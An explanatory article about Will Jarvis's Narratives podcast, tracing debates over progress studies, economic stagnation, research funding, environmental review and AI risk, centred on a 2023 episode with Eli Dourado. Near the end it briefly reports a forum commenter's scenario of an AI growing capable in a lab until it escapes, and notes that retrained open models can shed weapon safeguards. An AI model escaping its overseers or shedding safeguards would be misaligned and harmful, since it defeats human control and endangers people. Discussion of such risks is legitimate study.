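# Progress, stagnation and AI risk on Will Jarvis's Narratives podcast

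## The podcast and the idea of progress behind it

*Narratives* was an interview podcast about progress, meaning the long rise in living standards and the science and technology behind it. Will Jarvis, an American entrepreneur, hosted it and released an episode almost every week from the summer of 2020 to the summer of 2023, and one more in July 2024. Many of his guests thought that growth and science in rich countries had slowed down and that people could speed them up again. A few came to talk about the danger of advanced AI. Their fear of what one new technology will do is in some tension with the complaint that new technology comes too slowly.

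### The show

Jarvis started the podcast with his father, Dr David Jarvis. On the show's host page, Jarvis (2020) called them "a father and son duo interested in narratives". In the first episode, dated 28 July 2020, they talked about their love of stories, a trip to Oxford, and Christopher Armitage, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who had studied under Tolkien and Lewis. The second episode ranged from the Opium Wars to the persecution of the Uyghurs. By winter most episodes were interviews.

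David Jarvis kept his place in the opening words for about a year. In March 2021 Jarvis (2021), in *America, the Urban/Rural Divide and Girard with Zak Slayback*, was still introducing himself "along with my dad". The Narratives website has the same formula for episode 54, in early August, and a new one without the father for episode 55. By the end of that month Jarvis (2021), in *Progress, Petroleum, and the Future with Brad Harris*, was simply "your host". (The transcripts are machine-made, and it shows: in the March one the host's first words come out as "Hey folks, I'm well Jarvis".)

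Lars Doucet, a video game developer turned writer on land economics, later became the usual co-host. He first appeared as a guest in September 2021 to talk about Henry George, the nineteenth-century American journalist who blamed rising land rents for inequality. George's followers, the Georgists, want governments to tax the value of land. The show notes list Doucet as co-host in the summer of 2022, and he was co-hosting again in May 2023. Land, housing and property tax took up a growing share of the schedule in those two years.

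The Narratives website promised an hour-long interview every Monday about what has improved since earlier times, what has got worse, and how people might reach "a better, more definite vision of the future". The word "definite" probably comes from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it in the book *Zero to One* for a future that people can picture and plan for, rather than one they merely expect to turn out well. Jarvis never said that the world was simply improving, and he booked plenty of guests who believed in decline.

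The Narratives episode list has 152 entries. The last one, with the writer Patrick McKenzie, is number 153, but the list skips numbers 14 and 49 and includes one unnumbered bonus episode.

### Jarvis outside the show

Jarvis is also co-founder and chief executive of Valuebase, which builds models for valuing land and buildings, mainly for local property tax assessors. Before that he was a researcher in residence at On Deck, a network for startup founders, according to The Deep End's *Raising from Sam Altman to Build Land Valuation Models with Will Jarvis* (2023). Valuebase had then just raised $1.6 million in a round led by Hydrazine, an investment firm belonging to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

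Will Jarvis, who hosts *Narratives w/Will Jarvis*, is also a founder of Valuebase. The notes to episode 150 list an introduction to the "assessment matters podcast", and Jarvis hosts a show called *Assessment Matters* for Valuebase. Lars Doucet is the other link between the podcast and the company. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Lars Doucet — Progress, poverty, Georgism, & why rent is too damn high* introduces Valuebase as Doucet's startup, with Altman as lead investor.

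This affects how to read Jarvis on AI, because the case for the investment assumes that AI succeeds. *Enhancing Property Value Accuracy with Ensemble Modeling Techniques*, a slide deck by Jarvis and Parkinson for a conference of property assessors, laid out what they called Altman's plan. Under this plan, artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do the full range of human mental work) raises productivity and automates away everyone's job. Real estate then gains value, and a tax on it pays for a universal basic income. The plan can work only if AGI arrives and a working society still exists afterwards, with land to tax.

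The dates limit how much that interest could have influenced the podcast. *Valuebase Secures $6.3 Million in Series Seed Funding to Accelerate Growth*, the company's announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy, gives its start as August 2022, while the slides give 2023. Jarvis recorded his main interviews with AI safety researchers before either date. His February 2023 episode with the economist Eli Dourado, which compared stagnation with AI risk, came after the August 2022 date. The financial tie is a reason to read that conversation with some care, but it is not evidence that Jarvis would have spoken differently without it. When writing for assessors, he makes modest claims for the technology. In *The 3 p.m. Problem*, Jarvis (2026) called most AI in their field "pattern recognition at scale" and wrote that it does not replace an appraiser's judgment.

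### Progress studies

Many of the guests came from the progress studies movement, which was barely a year older than the podcast. In July 2019 Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published "We Need a New Science of Progress" in *The Atlantic*. Cowen put the main passages on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They proposed a discipline called progress studies to study progress, by which they meant "economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" of the sort that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries.

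They complained that scholars studied progress in pieces. Their example was how best to pick out and train the most gifted students. Psychometricians study which tests predict success, sociologists study how networks find talented people, and other researchers study clusters of artistic creativity. Economists such as Raj Chetty have examined the backgrounds and communities that produce innovators. These researchers do not necessarily attend the same conferences or publish in the same journals, so no single field covers the practical question.

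Collison and Cowen also wanted the field to "concoct policies and prescriptions" that help people generate "useful progress". Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019), a friendly reply posted on a technology policy blog two weeks after their article, quotes this passage. It argues that such a science is possible and worth the effort, even if it can only be inexact. Others complained on Twitter that Collison and Cowen's article ignored earlier work. Cowen answered that it discussed earlier work in at least nine paragraphs, and that the economics of innovation deserved a much larger place within economics.

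Anyone who wants to speed up progress has to decide which technologies count as progress, and the word "useful" doesn't settle that. People who agree about vaccines, nuclear power and housing can disagree completely about AI.

Collison keeps a web page of responses to the article. Jason Crawford, Eli Dourado, José Luis Ricón, Matt Clancy and Noah Smith are all on it, and all were later guests on Jarvis's *Narratives*. So were Saloni Dattani and Sam Bowman, two of the founders of *Works in Progress*, an online magazine that Collison lists first.

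Crawford, who writes *The Roots of Progress*, a website on the history of technology and industry and the philosophy of progress, was an early guest. He appeared on episode 27, which the Narratives episode list dates to 1 February 2021. In the show notes for *Progress with Jason Crawford*, Jarvis gave the topic as what progress is, what it isn't, and how to accelerate it. The accompanying reading list covers both progress and stagnation. Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* is a long statistical case that life has got better, and Deirdre McCloskey's *Bourgeois Equality* is an account of how the modern world got rich. The list also includes Thiel on technological stagnation and Ross Douthat's *The Decadent Society*, which is about rich countries that have stopped advancing. Progress studies needs both subjects, because a slowdown in growth would hardly matter if growth had never done much for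 people.

### The Great Stagnation in numbers

This slowdown in productivity growth in rich countries since the early 1970s is known as the Great Stagnation, after a short book Cowen published in 2011. The usual measure is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists get it by subtraction:

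TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

Suppose an economy's output grows by 3% in a year, its stock of machines and buildings by 3%, and its hours of work by 1%. If a third of income goes to capital and two thirds to labour, extra capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and extra labour for about 0.67. The remaining 1.33 points are TFP. People read this remainder as technological progress, which is fair as a first approximation. But it also includes every error in measuring the other terms, and the effect of anything else that lets an economy get more from the same inputs, such as better management or a shift of workers into more productive firms.

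How large was the fall? Introducing an interview with Dourado on another podcast, Marshall Kosloff gave TFP growth as 2% a year in the period after the Second World War and 0.3% by 2005. The gap between two such rates looks small and compounds into something very large. At a steady growth rate g, a quantity doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Level after 50 years (start = 1) |
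|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 2.69 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 1.28 |
| 0.3% | 231 | 1.16 |

Productivity that grows at 2% a year doubles twice in a lifetime of seventy years, while at 0.5% it does not double once. After fifty years at 0.5%, a country has a little under half the productivity it would have had at 2%, which is why the progress movement sees slow growth as urgent. The rates in the table are constant, but real rates vary. American productivity growth, for example, picked up for roughly a decade from the mid-1990s, as firms adopted computers and the internet, and then slowed again.

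The comparison also assumes that 2% was achievable. Cowen argued in 2011 that the United States had used up its easy gains, such as those from cheap land and from educating people who had had little schooling. If he is right, the postwar rate depended partly on gains that could not be repeated, and some of the missing half was never achievable. The progress guests on *Narratives* tended to blame things that people could change, such as regulation and how science is funded.

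### AI risk on the same show

A different set of guests uses two more terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Both terms apply to the fear that someone will build AI more capable than its makers before anyone knows how to align it.

A country that stagnates for fifty years ends up poorer than it might have been, but it can start growing again, whereas extinction caused by AI would be permanent. However, economists have already measured stagnation, while an AI catastrophe is a contested forecast. Which problem a person would work on first depends largely on how much weight they give to each of these facts.

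Jarvis gave airtime to both kinds of guest, often within weeks of each other:

| Date | No. | Guest | Subject, from the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2021 | 27 | Jason Crawford | Progress |
| 29 March 2021 | 35 | Eli Dourado | Stagnation, regulation and the future |
| 13 September 2021 | 59 | Katja Grace | AI and existential risks |
| 24 January 2022 | 78 | Alec Stapp | The Institute for Progress |
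| 28 February 2022 | 83 | Buck Shlegeris | AI safety |
| 2 May 2022 | 92 | Holden Karnofsky | AI, philanthropy and the future |
| 19 September 2022 | 112 | Emad Mostaque | AI, alignment and Stable Diffusion |
| 17 October 2022 | 118 | Jeffrey Ladish | Security, AI and abundance |
| 27 February 2023 | 137 | Eli Dourado | LLMs, stagnation and alignment |

Grace founded AI Impacts, a project known for surveying AI researchers about when they expect machines to match people. Her Narratives episode came a week before Doucet's on land and video games, which gives a fair idea of the show's range. Shlegeris worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, and Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Shlegeris appeared on Narratives in early 2022, five weeks after Stapp, who had founded the Institute for Progress with Caleb Watney the year before.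 The institute's mission statement pairs faster scientific and industrial progress with safeguarding humanity's future, so people were already combining the two aims.

All three of those safety interviews came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the danger of AI was still mostly a topic for specialists. Dourado's second visit came three months after the release, and the episode's title referred to large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems of which ChatGPT is the best known.

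AI was never the show's main subject. Of the 140 listed episodes from number 13 onward, ten have AI, machine learning, LLMs or existential risk in the title, and thirteen have progress, stagnation or innovation. Only the title of Dourado's second episode has a term from both groups, and 118 titles have none of these terms. Titles are a crude guide, though, because an hour's conversation can cover subjects the title doesn't mention.

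## What the progress guests said was holding back growth and science

The progress guests blamed how universities and funders organise research, delays in environmental review, and shortages of housing and energy. They said less about Cowen's idea that the easy gains have run out, and several of them doubted that science had slowed at all.

### Research institutions

Ben Reinhardt told Jarvis in December 2020, in *Innovation Systems with Ben Reinhardt*, that every institution works under constraints, and that some technologies don't fit within the constraints of any institution we have. He came to this view while looking for a way to bring "more awesome sci fi" into the world. He tried a PhD, then a job at the augmented-reality company Magic Leap, then work at a firm that invests in new startups, but none of them suited the technology he had in mind.

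Venture capital fund managers, for example, must ask their investors for new money every few years, and to get it they have to show that the companies they hold have gained value. They can put a price on a startup only when it raises another round. So they avoid anything whose value doesn't climb in regular, visible steps, even if they are willing to wait ten years for the payoff. A new kind of system, such as a new way of using computers, is a bad fit because it needs several components that are worth little separately. A company under pressure to show rising numbers tries to sell the components, which keeps delaying the full system, so nobody ever builds it. Reinhardt thought this kind of pressure had hurt Magic Leap.

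Large companies used to pay for such work. Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, the most admired corporate laboratories, both belonged to monopolies, whose profits funded them. Both still do research, but Reinhardt thinks competition took away the spare time and money that had made them special. He also offered what he called a "wacky theory" that corporate research works well only when it addresses a threat to the parent company's survival. Google's threats come from software, so it funds excellent software research, including DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It has no comparable reason to invent new machines or materials.

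Universities have little slack either. In one afternoon, a professor who is a friend of Reinhardt's went from arguing with an undergraduate about a midterm grade to planning five or ten years of research. Tenure committees judge young academics by the papers they publish and the grants they win in their first few years, then expect those who get tenure to take on twenty-year projects.

Adam Marblestone, who trained in physics and moved into neuroscience, described a narrower problem. He told Jarvis (2021), in *Neuroscience, FROs and Biology with Adam Marblestone*, that biomedical research consists mostly of small labs that compete for similar grants and train students to do the same. His example was mapping the circuits of the brain. A graduate student might invent a chemistry for labelling neurons in different colours, but nobody can use it until somebody else builds a much faster microscope.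 Working on one piece is risky for a student who needs a good paper within two years. Investors don't want the project either, since it costs around $50 million, starts with mice, and would benefit medicine or AI only in the distant future.

Marblestone's remedy is the focused research organization (FRO), typically a nonprofit with a chief executive, about twenty staff and tens of millions of dollars, which builds one tool or dataset that a whole field needs. He had tried the alternatives. At Kernel, a brain-technology startup with a billionaire's backing, he could track down a government lab's best former postdocs and have them at work in Los Angeles within weeks, but the company needed a product soon. He later became chief executive of Convergent Research, which sets up FROs, and appears under that title in the Institute for Progress' *The Metascience 101 Podcast Series*. (Metascience is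 the study of how science is funded and organised, and how it could work better.)

Alexey Guzey, founder of the nonprofit New Science, complained of too little competition. In *New Science with Alexey Guzey* (Jarvis, 2021), he criticized the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, whose budget he put at about $40 billion a year. He argued that with so much money and so many clever people, the system will produce discoveries even if it works badly. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, and Guzey cited, but only half accepted, the argument that the doubling hid problems that needed reform.

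Guzey doubted that even the head of the NIH could change it much, so he wanted to build new institutions beside it. This is hard to do. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives scientists long, unrestricted funding, but it picks people who have already succeeded under the NIH. And researchers at an independent institute who expect to need a university job in a few years will keep writing the papers that universities reward. Guzey planned to recruit people who were about to quit science, and to offer them longer commitments as his programme grew.

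Reinhardt thought competition ruined the laboratories, while Guzey thought a lack of it ruined the NIH. Both can be right if scientists need protection from competition but the bodies that fund them need to face it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and Reinhardt's preferred model, combines some protection with some pressure. Its hundred or so programme managers have great freedom to design ambitious projects across universities and companies, but all leave after five years, however well they have done.

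Reinhardt, Marblestone and Guzey all discussed Donald Braben, who had run a programme at the oil company BP that gave hand-picked scientists money with almost no conditions. Guzey liked the approach but called it high variance because everything depends on one person's taste. Marblestone suspected that others could learn that taste. Reinhardt would use the method for pure research by very small groups, not for everybody with an idea. None of them offered a controlled comparison, and Guzey admitted that any estimate of the extra science would be speculative.

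In *The Good Science Project* (Jarvis, 2022), the organization's head, Stuart Buck, discussed a more measurable symptom, the rising age of NIH grantees. Scientists with PhDs typically won their first major NIH grant at about 36 in 1980, but were past 40 by the 2010s. Longer training accounts for some of the rise, but it also means that scientists spend more of their best years working on somebody else's problems.

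### Environmental review

Eli Dourado, an economist then at Utah State University, worried most about the big physical industries, such as energy, transport and housing. He had worked at Boom, a company developing supersonic airliners, and the show notes for his March 2021 Narratives episode list both the Concorde and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Two months later, on a City Journal podcast (2021), he blamed regulation and complacency for holding back technologies that were nearly ready. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Eli Dourado on Supersonic Jet Flight, Energy & Climate Innovation*, a summary of another interview, gives the strongest version of his case, calling NEPA "the major regulatory mistake" that slowed nuclear power and the building of infrastructure.

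NEPA took effect in January 1970. Before a federal agency approves a project that is likely to affect the environment significantly, it must write a statement of the effects and the alternatives. The agency may still approve a harmful project. But opponents can sue, arguing that it overlooked something, and a judge can cancel the approval until the agency has studied the matter again, so officials protect themselves by studying everything. The White House found that statements finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average.

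These delays fall heavily on clean energy because so much of it is still unbuilt. In February 2023 Dourado told Jarvis, in *LLMs, Stagnation, and Alignment*, that climate campaigners had started to notice the problem, which he considered the best news of the previous eighteen months. The campaigners wanted many projects built within ten years, and each might need a review. Opponents of offshore wind were already suing, ostensibly over animals such as crabs. Somebody had also used NEPA to challenge President Biden's decision to stop building the border wall.

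Dourado called the reforms themselves marginal. Biden's White House had reversed some of the rule changes made under Trump and was reconsidering others, and he thought Senator Joe Manchin's permitting bill would not have changed much. He expected Congress to pass something weak, notice after a few years that little had been built, and try again. He said a president can't repeal an act of Congress, but one who cared enough could do "quite a lot without Congress". He was working out what steps such a president could take.

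The weak reform came four months later, in June 2023, when Congress gave agencies two years to complete a full environmental statement and, for most projects, limited it to 150 pages. In February 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality published a rule withdrawing the NEPA regulations that had guided every federal agency since 1978, leaving each agency to rely on its own procedures.

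The Supreme Court went further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had cancelled the federal approval because the roughly 3,600-page review did not deal adequately with extra drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other. The justices reversed that ruling without dissent. They told judges to defer substantially to agencies about how much to study, and held that an agency need not examine separate projects that the one under review might encourage. The decision addresses the cause of Dourado's complaint, because agencies write such long reviews for fear of losing in court.

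Dourado was right that a president could do a lot alone to speed up projects. But the next president can rewrite the rules again, and a president can also use that power to block clean projects, as the same administration did in January 2025 when it stopped new approvals for offshore wind.

Environmental review under NEPA is a convincing reason why the United States builds few power lines, but it leaves much of the Great Stagnation unexplained. Although American productivity growth slowed within a few years of the law, growth also slowed in Western Europe and Japan, which had different laws. American productivity growth then picked up in the mid-1990s with NEPA still in place.

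### Housing, immigration and energy

Some of that help might come from housing. According to its description, Sam Bowman's 2022 Narratives episode covered "the housing theory of everything", which is also the title of an essay he wrote with John Myers and Ben Southwood. They argue that limits on building in the most productive cities keep workers away from the jobs where they would produce most, and worsen many other problems, from inequality to low birth rates. The economics is fairly standard, but letting people move to better jobs raises the level of output only once. It raises the long-run rate of growth only if people who live close together also come up with more new ideas.

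Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, widened the list to include abundant energy, housing, healthcare and dignity, and discussed the success of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") campaign for more building. The investor Minn Kim's episode covered immigration and industrial progress. According to Narratives, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress talked about how policy changes and how to speed up science. By the time Lindsey (2024) interviewed Dourado in *Abundance and collapse, with Eli Dourado*, people from several political camps had gathered under the name "abundance" to remove artificial limits on supply.

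Brad Harris, a historian of technology, gave the fullest account of energy on *Narratives*, and it was a historical one. He said whalers hunted out the whales in one ocean after another until a voyage could last four years. Rockefeller and others then sold kerosene to people who needed lamp oil, and threw away the gasoline. Over the following decades, chemists found uses for the rest of the oil. One result was polyethylene, which makers of plastic bags get almost free because it is a by-product of fuel. Harris compared the refiners to the Chicago meatpackers, who had invested so much in processing pigs that they couldn't afford to waste any part of one.

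Harris had called his dissertation's argument "oil saved the whales", a phrase he admitted was meant to provoke people. But whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, many of them from ships that burned oil. His larger point was that cheap petroleum let people continue a way of life that was already using up its materials, and so put the problem off for a century. The whaling record doesn't undermine that point, and may even support it. He thought it "absolutely insane" not to embrace nuclear power. Carlos Araque, who runs the geothermal drilling company Quaise, went further in an episode that Narratives billed as explaining why only geothermal and nuclear energy can meet humanity's needs.

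### Are ideas getting harder to find?

All these explanations depend on something having slowed. Reinhardt accepted the Great Stagnation, but Marblestone disliked treating "science" as one thing. He said quantum computing was doing stunningly well, even by 1960s standards. Harris wasn't convinced that science was slowing either. He said historians a few centuries from now might group the periods differently, and the twenty-first century might turn out to be a shift to something very different, with AI then outdoing all of it.

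Guzey disagreed most openly. He granted that the easy, enormous gains, such as doctors starting to wash their hands, have already been made. But he argued that each discovery raises several new questions, so biologists have more to work on than ever and are learning faster. Their work doesn't lengthen lives much yet because a patient cured of one disease soon dies of another. He argued that the gains will grow as fewer diseases remain. The argument is ingenious, but nobody can yet observe the progress he claims in the death rate.

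The best-known measurements come from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from an identity:

productivity growth = research productivity × number of researchers

They count "effective" researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. On that measure, American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Together, these changes put growth at 23/41, or about 56%, of its old rate. Research productivity halves roughly every thirteen years, so a country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. Particular industries show the same pattern. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

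This competes with the guests' explanation. If discoveries keep getting harder to make, growth will slow even under the best institutions, and the obvious remedy is more researchers, whether through immigration, population growth or AI. The chip result is especially hard to explain by blaming universities, because chipmakers don't depend on NIH grants and have strong commercial reasons to spend their research money well.

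But the ratio doesn't explain why each researcher achieves less. Research productivity falls when professors spend half the week on grant applications, just as it does when problems get harder. Another possible cause, suggested by University of Chicago sociologist James Evans, is that scientists flooded with papers keep citing the same few, which leaves new work less chance of displacing old. A steady decline in research productivity since the 1930s also doesn't explain why growth dropped sharply in the early 1970s and again around 2005. Dourado and Lindsey also discussed how most productivity growth happens outside the research lab, as firms put known ideas to use, a stage at which permits and zoning matter a great deal.

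The economist Matt Clancy, who discussed the economics of innovation on *Narratives* in November 2021, was well qualified to judge this question. A few months earlier, Yeoh (2021) had discussed with him whether progress was stagnating at all, in *Matt Clancy on innovation studies, progress and remote work*. On the evidence above, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas probably explains much of the long decline in research productivity, while rules and institutions are more likely to explain why particular industries, such as nuclear power, stalled when they did.

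### Where danger came up

Reinhardt talked at some length about existential threats as a source of motivation. Medieval people built cathedrals because they believed their souls were at stake, and he wondered whether a culture could make itself feel threatened by the right things. Guzey spoke approvingly of people who work on humanity's survival over the next million years, but didn't connect their work to the technology he hoped to speed up. The danger Harris raised was climate change, though he also remarked that people are clever but not necessarily wise, and tend to solve a problem without considering the new ones the solution creates.

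AI risk came up in Dourado's 2023 conversation. The descriptions of the Buck, Bowman, Watney and Smith episodes don't mention technological danger, but that is weak evidence that those guests didn't discuss it, because Marblestone spent several minutes on AI safety and the description of his episode doesn't mention it either.

Marblestone said he took various existential risks seriously, and that the progress community sometimes dismissed them as if worrying about them conflicted with wanting progress. He said most people discussing AI safety imagined an AI with a single goal, whereas a brain seems to train thousands of parts on different signals, which might make the safety problem quite different. He supported the research already under way, but couldn't have told a programme manager what to fund. He also felt a little bad about having once promoted FROs as small Manhattan Projects, since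 the original produced the atomic bomb.

He did not want to slow AI down, and pointed out that progress in AI had prompted the safety research. Jarvis agreed. He said safety was worth thinking about, but halting research would be very bad because computing was one of the few fields where people could still make a lot of progress without the Food and Drug Administration stopping them.

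## Jarvis and Eli Dourado on stagnation as the nearer danger

Jarvis returned to AI safety in a February 2023 conversation with Eli Dourado, where he stated most plainly what worried him more. Roughly the first two thirds of the twenty-two-minute episode, number 137, are about AI.

### Two apocalypses

Jarvis had just finished a couple of conference submissions in about fifteen minutes with ChatGPT's help, after expecting them to take a full day. He thought LLMs were one of the few areas of innovation left in the economy. He called the attitude of people who wanted to stop them Luddite and compared it to the kind of Protestantism that expects the world to end soon, as in the Book of Revelation. He was much more worried about "the stagnation Apocalypse that is upon us immediately" than about the "somewhat more imaginary alignment problem".

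He still wanted people to think about alignment, but not to slow progress because of it. He gave no probability of disaster and didn't say what evidence would change his mind.

Jarvis later told Dourado that he had heard a different view in Berkeley, California, where many AI safety researchers live. At a house party there, he had met a well-known blogger from the rationalist community, a movement that studies how to reason well and worries a good deal about AI. The blogger told him that AI would kill everybody within ten years, and had apparently stopped saving for retirement. Jarvis called this view and Dourado's "diametrically opposed", and sided with Dourado. But they could both be right, because the blogger was talking about what powerful AI could do, and Dourado about how much AI would raise productivity in heavily regulated industries.

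The comparison with religion is partly fair. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so anyone who predicts it again should have to produce evidence. But the comparison doesn't show whether they have any. Nuclear weapons inspired apocalyptic talk too, and they can destroy cities. Alignment researchers base their arguments on the training and behavior of AI systems, and Jarvis and Dourado discussed neither.

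### Dourado's case that AI won't end the stagnation

Dourado came on the show to discuss *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay he had published the month before. In it he asks what happens if AI changes everything except the economy. He starts from the economist Robert Solow's 1987 joke that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. As a teenager, Dourado was sure the web would change the world. He told Jarvis that it did, but that it "didn't change the economy". He thought younger AI enthusiasts had not yet been through that disappointment.

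The web is a less clear precedent than Dourado suggests, because productivity grew fast between 1995 and 2005. He thinks that was arguably due to China opening up to trade. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, credits computers for the same period of growth, when output per hour rose by about 3% a year. If Frey is right, digital technology did raise growth, but only briefly.

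Another objection is that the statistics miss free products such as Wikipedia and the Linux operating system. In a 2024 interview with Dourado, Lindsey replied that the statistics have always missed a lot. He cited Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel's estimate that the rise in life expectancy between 1900 and 1950 was worth about as much as all the growth in measured output. Dourado agreed. Unmeasured gains can explain a slowdown only if they have grown, and neither man saw good evidence that they had.

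The essay then goes through four large industries and asks what is holding each of them back:

- In housing, the main cost in big cities comes from limits on how people may use land, which a computer can't repeal. Dourado had once expected the internet to break the hold of estate agents, who still took nearly 6% of the price of most American homes.
- In energy, AI might find new battery materials or improve turbines, but a developer would still face years of permits and lawsuits.
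- In transport, federal law had banned supersonic flight over the United States for fifty years, and the Biden administration opposed cutting even one worker from the crew of a freight train.
- In health, AI could help most by making new drugs cheaper to bring to market. But the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry.

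Dourado was sure that AI would transform the media, because nobody needs an environmental review to publish a newsletter. But the media make up only about 2% of GDP, though they feel more important to people who spend all day in front of a screen. He also doubted that people need much more to read and watch. As a child in Portugal he had two television channels, and he now has perhaps a million times as much to choose from. Another millionfold increase might not change his life at all.

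On the podcast he added a test for office work. Word processors had let firms do without typing pools, so he wanted to know when firms would start laying people off because an AI model could do their jobs. Until then, he said, "we're not really getting more productive". He suspected much of the new output would be padding. One person would use AI to expand a few facts into a long application, and another would use it to summarize the application.

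That test is too strict, because productivity is output divided by hours worked. If a hundred people produce 20% more in the same hours, their productivity has risen by 20% and nobody has lost a job. Dourado needed to show that the extra output had little value, and his example of the padded application illustrates how that could happen.

Dourado's last worry was complacency. If people believe that AI will soon produce everything in abundance, they may wait for it and neglect the political work of changing the rules. Jarvis shared this worry, and said that if there wasn't much to LLMs, the economy might be in even worse shape than the pessimists thought.

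### How much can one cheap input do?

Dourado's point about the media is an example of a more general argument. Charles Jones, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, argues that an economy depends on its "weak links", the tasks that stay slow while others speed up. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives his example of software, which is also about 2% of the American economy. If software became free tomorrow, the economy would grow somewhat, but people would still need houses, fuel and surgeons. In another of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all mental work, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%.

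A standard formula gives the same answer. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of all inputs free and unlimited while the quantity of everything else stays fixed. The gain in output is then

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)) − 1

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the economy can replace one input with another. The formula applies only when σ is below 1. A value near 0 means inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

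| Share of inputs that AI makes free | Gain if σ = 0.2 | Gain if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 19% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 900% |

The first row supports Dourado, because even unlimited free media would add very little to GDP, whichever value of σ is right. The other rows show how much his conclusion depends on AI staying in a small part of the economy. Once AI can do half the work, the gain could be modest or enormous, and economists don't know σ well enough to say which.

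Peter McCluskey raised a related objection in the comments on *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a summary posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong. He argued that even if all of Dourado's big industries remain stagnant, demand for AI could make the semiconductor industry grow until it drives the whole economy. He calculated that this would happen by about 2040 if the industry grew by 30% a year, and by about 2030 if it doubled every year.

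### Who decides what a model may say

Dourado also told Jarvis that if companies tried to make sure LLMs never said anything offensive, the models would become part of the culture war. People would fight over where to draw the line and who should draw it, as they already did over Twitter and Facebook. He instead wanted "credibly neutral" models with open-source code, which people could run on their own devices. He suggested new ways to fund them and to spread the training across many participants.

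He was right about the fight. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which told federal agencies to buy only LLMs that met its standard of ideological neutrality. Open models have worked less well as a remedy. They are now good and widely available, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites a March poll in which fewer than 6% of Americans who use AI used one. Many open models also come from China, and several of these avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, so open models aren't necessarily neutral.

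Dourado was thinking of offensive speech. Companies use many of the same methods to stop models from helping people make weapons, and anyone who can download and retrain a model can remove those protections too.

### Weak in the economy, dangerous elsewhere

Jarvis wanted to protect AI from its critics because it was a rare source of progress, but he then agreed with Dourado that it would probably do little for the economy. These views are hard to reconcile. If LLMs will barely affect housing, energy, transport and health, slowing them down would barely reduce growth. A delay could be a disaster if they are more powerful than that, but then the blogger in Berkeley has a stronger case.

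The two can be reconciled. Dourado thought AI could have huge benefits in medicine if the law allowed people to use it properly, so AI and reform might together achieve what neither could alone. A society that stops one new technology out of fear may also find it easier to stop the next. This position is reasonable, but it makes reform the urgent task, because a few years' delay in AI would do fairly little harm while the rules stay as they are.

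The larger gap in the argument is between economic effect and danger. In his essay, Dourado writes about growth and does not claim that AI is safe. Some of its first readers drew a lesson nearly opposite to Jarvis's. Verinia (2023), in *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, accepted most of the argument and concluded that AI might not transform the economy much until it was capable of taking over the world. A commenter on LessWrong described how that could happen. AI might keep getting more intelligent inside a laboratory while regulation limited its use outside, so that people underestimated it until it escaped.

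Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the point without assuming an escape. He argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because building something useful requires every link to work, while breaking one link can do great damage. His example is an AI with superhuman programming skill that somebody uses to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A county planning board, which can delay a power station for years, has no way to delay such an attack. The obstacles Dourado described would still slow dangers that need factories or robots.

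Jarvis didn't explain why he called stagnation an apocalypse, but Dourado gave Lindsey a possible reason a year later. He said that when many people see no improvement in their lives from one generation to the next, they turn to a nihilistic kind of populism. He drew on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who explains the collapse of past societies by diminishing returns to complexity. Each new layer of administration takes more resources and achieves less, until people no longer think the system is worth defending. Dourado was struck by Tainter's account of Romans who decided not to fight the invaders. He feared that a cynical country would fail to respond to its next crisis, even if it had the technology to do so.

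If he is right, stagnation could do lasting damage, and the case for treating it as an emergency is stronger than Jarvis made it sound. But every step from slow growth to populism to collapse is uncertain. Rich countries have had fifty years of slow growth without collapsing, so this danger is at least as speculative as the one Jarvis called imaginary.

### The forecast, with fourteen months to run

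Jarvis asked how people would look back on the excitement about LLMs in five years, which would be February 2028. Dourado expected the models to keep improving and to change media and advertising a great deal. He thought their effect on the big physical industries would "probably" be minimal, but could be larger if people didn't sabotage it. That condition makes his forecast harder to prove wrong.

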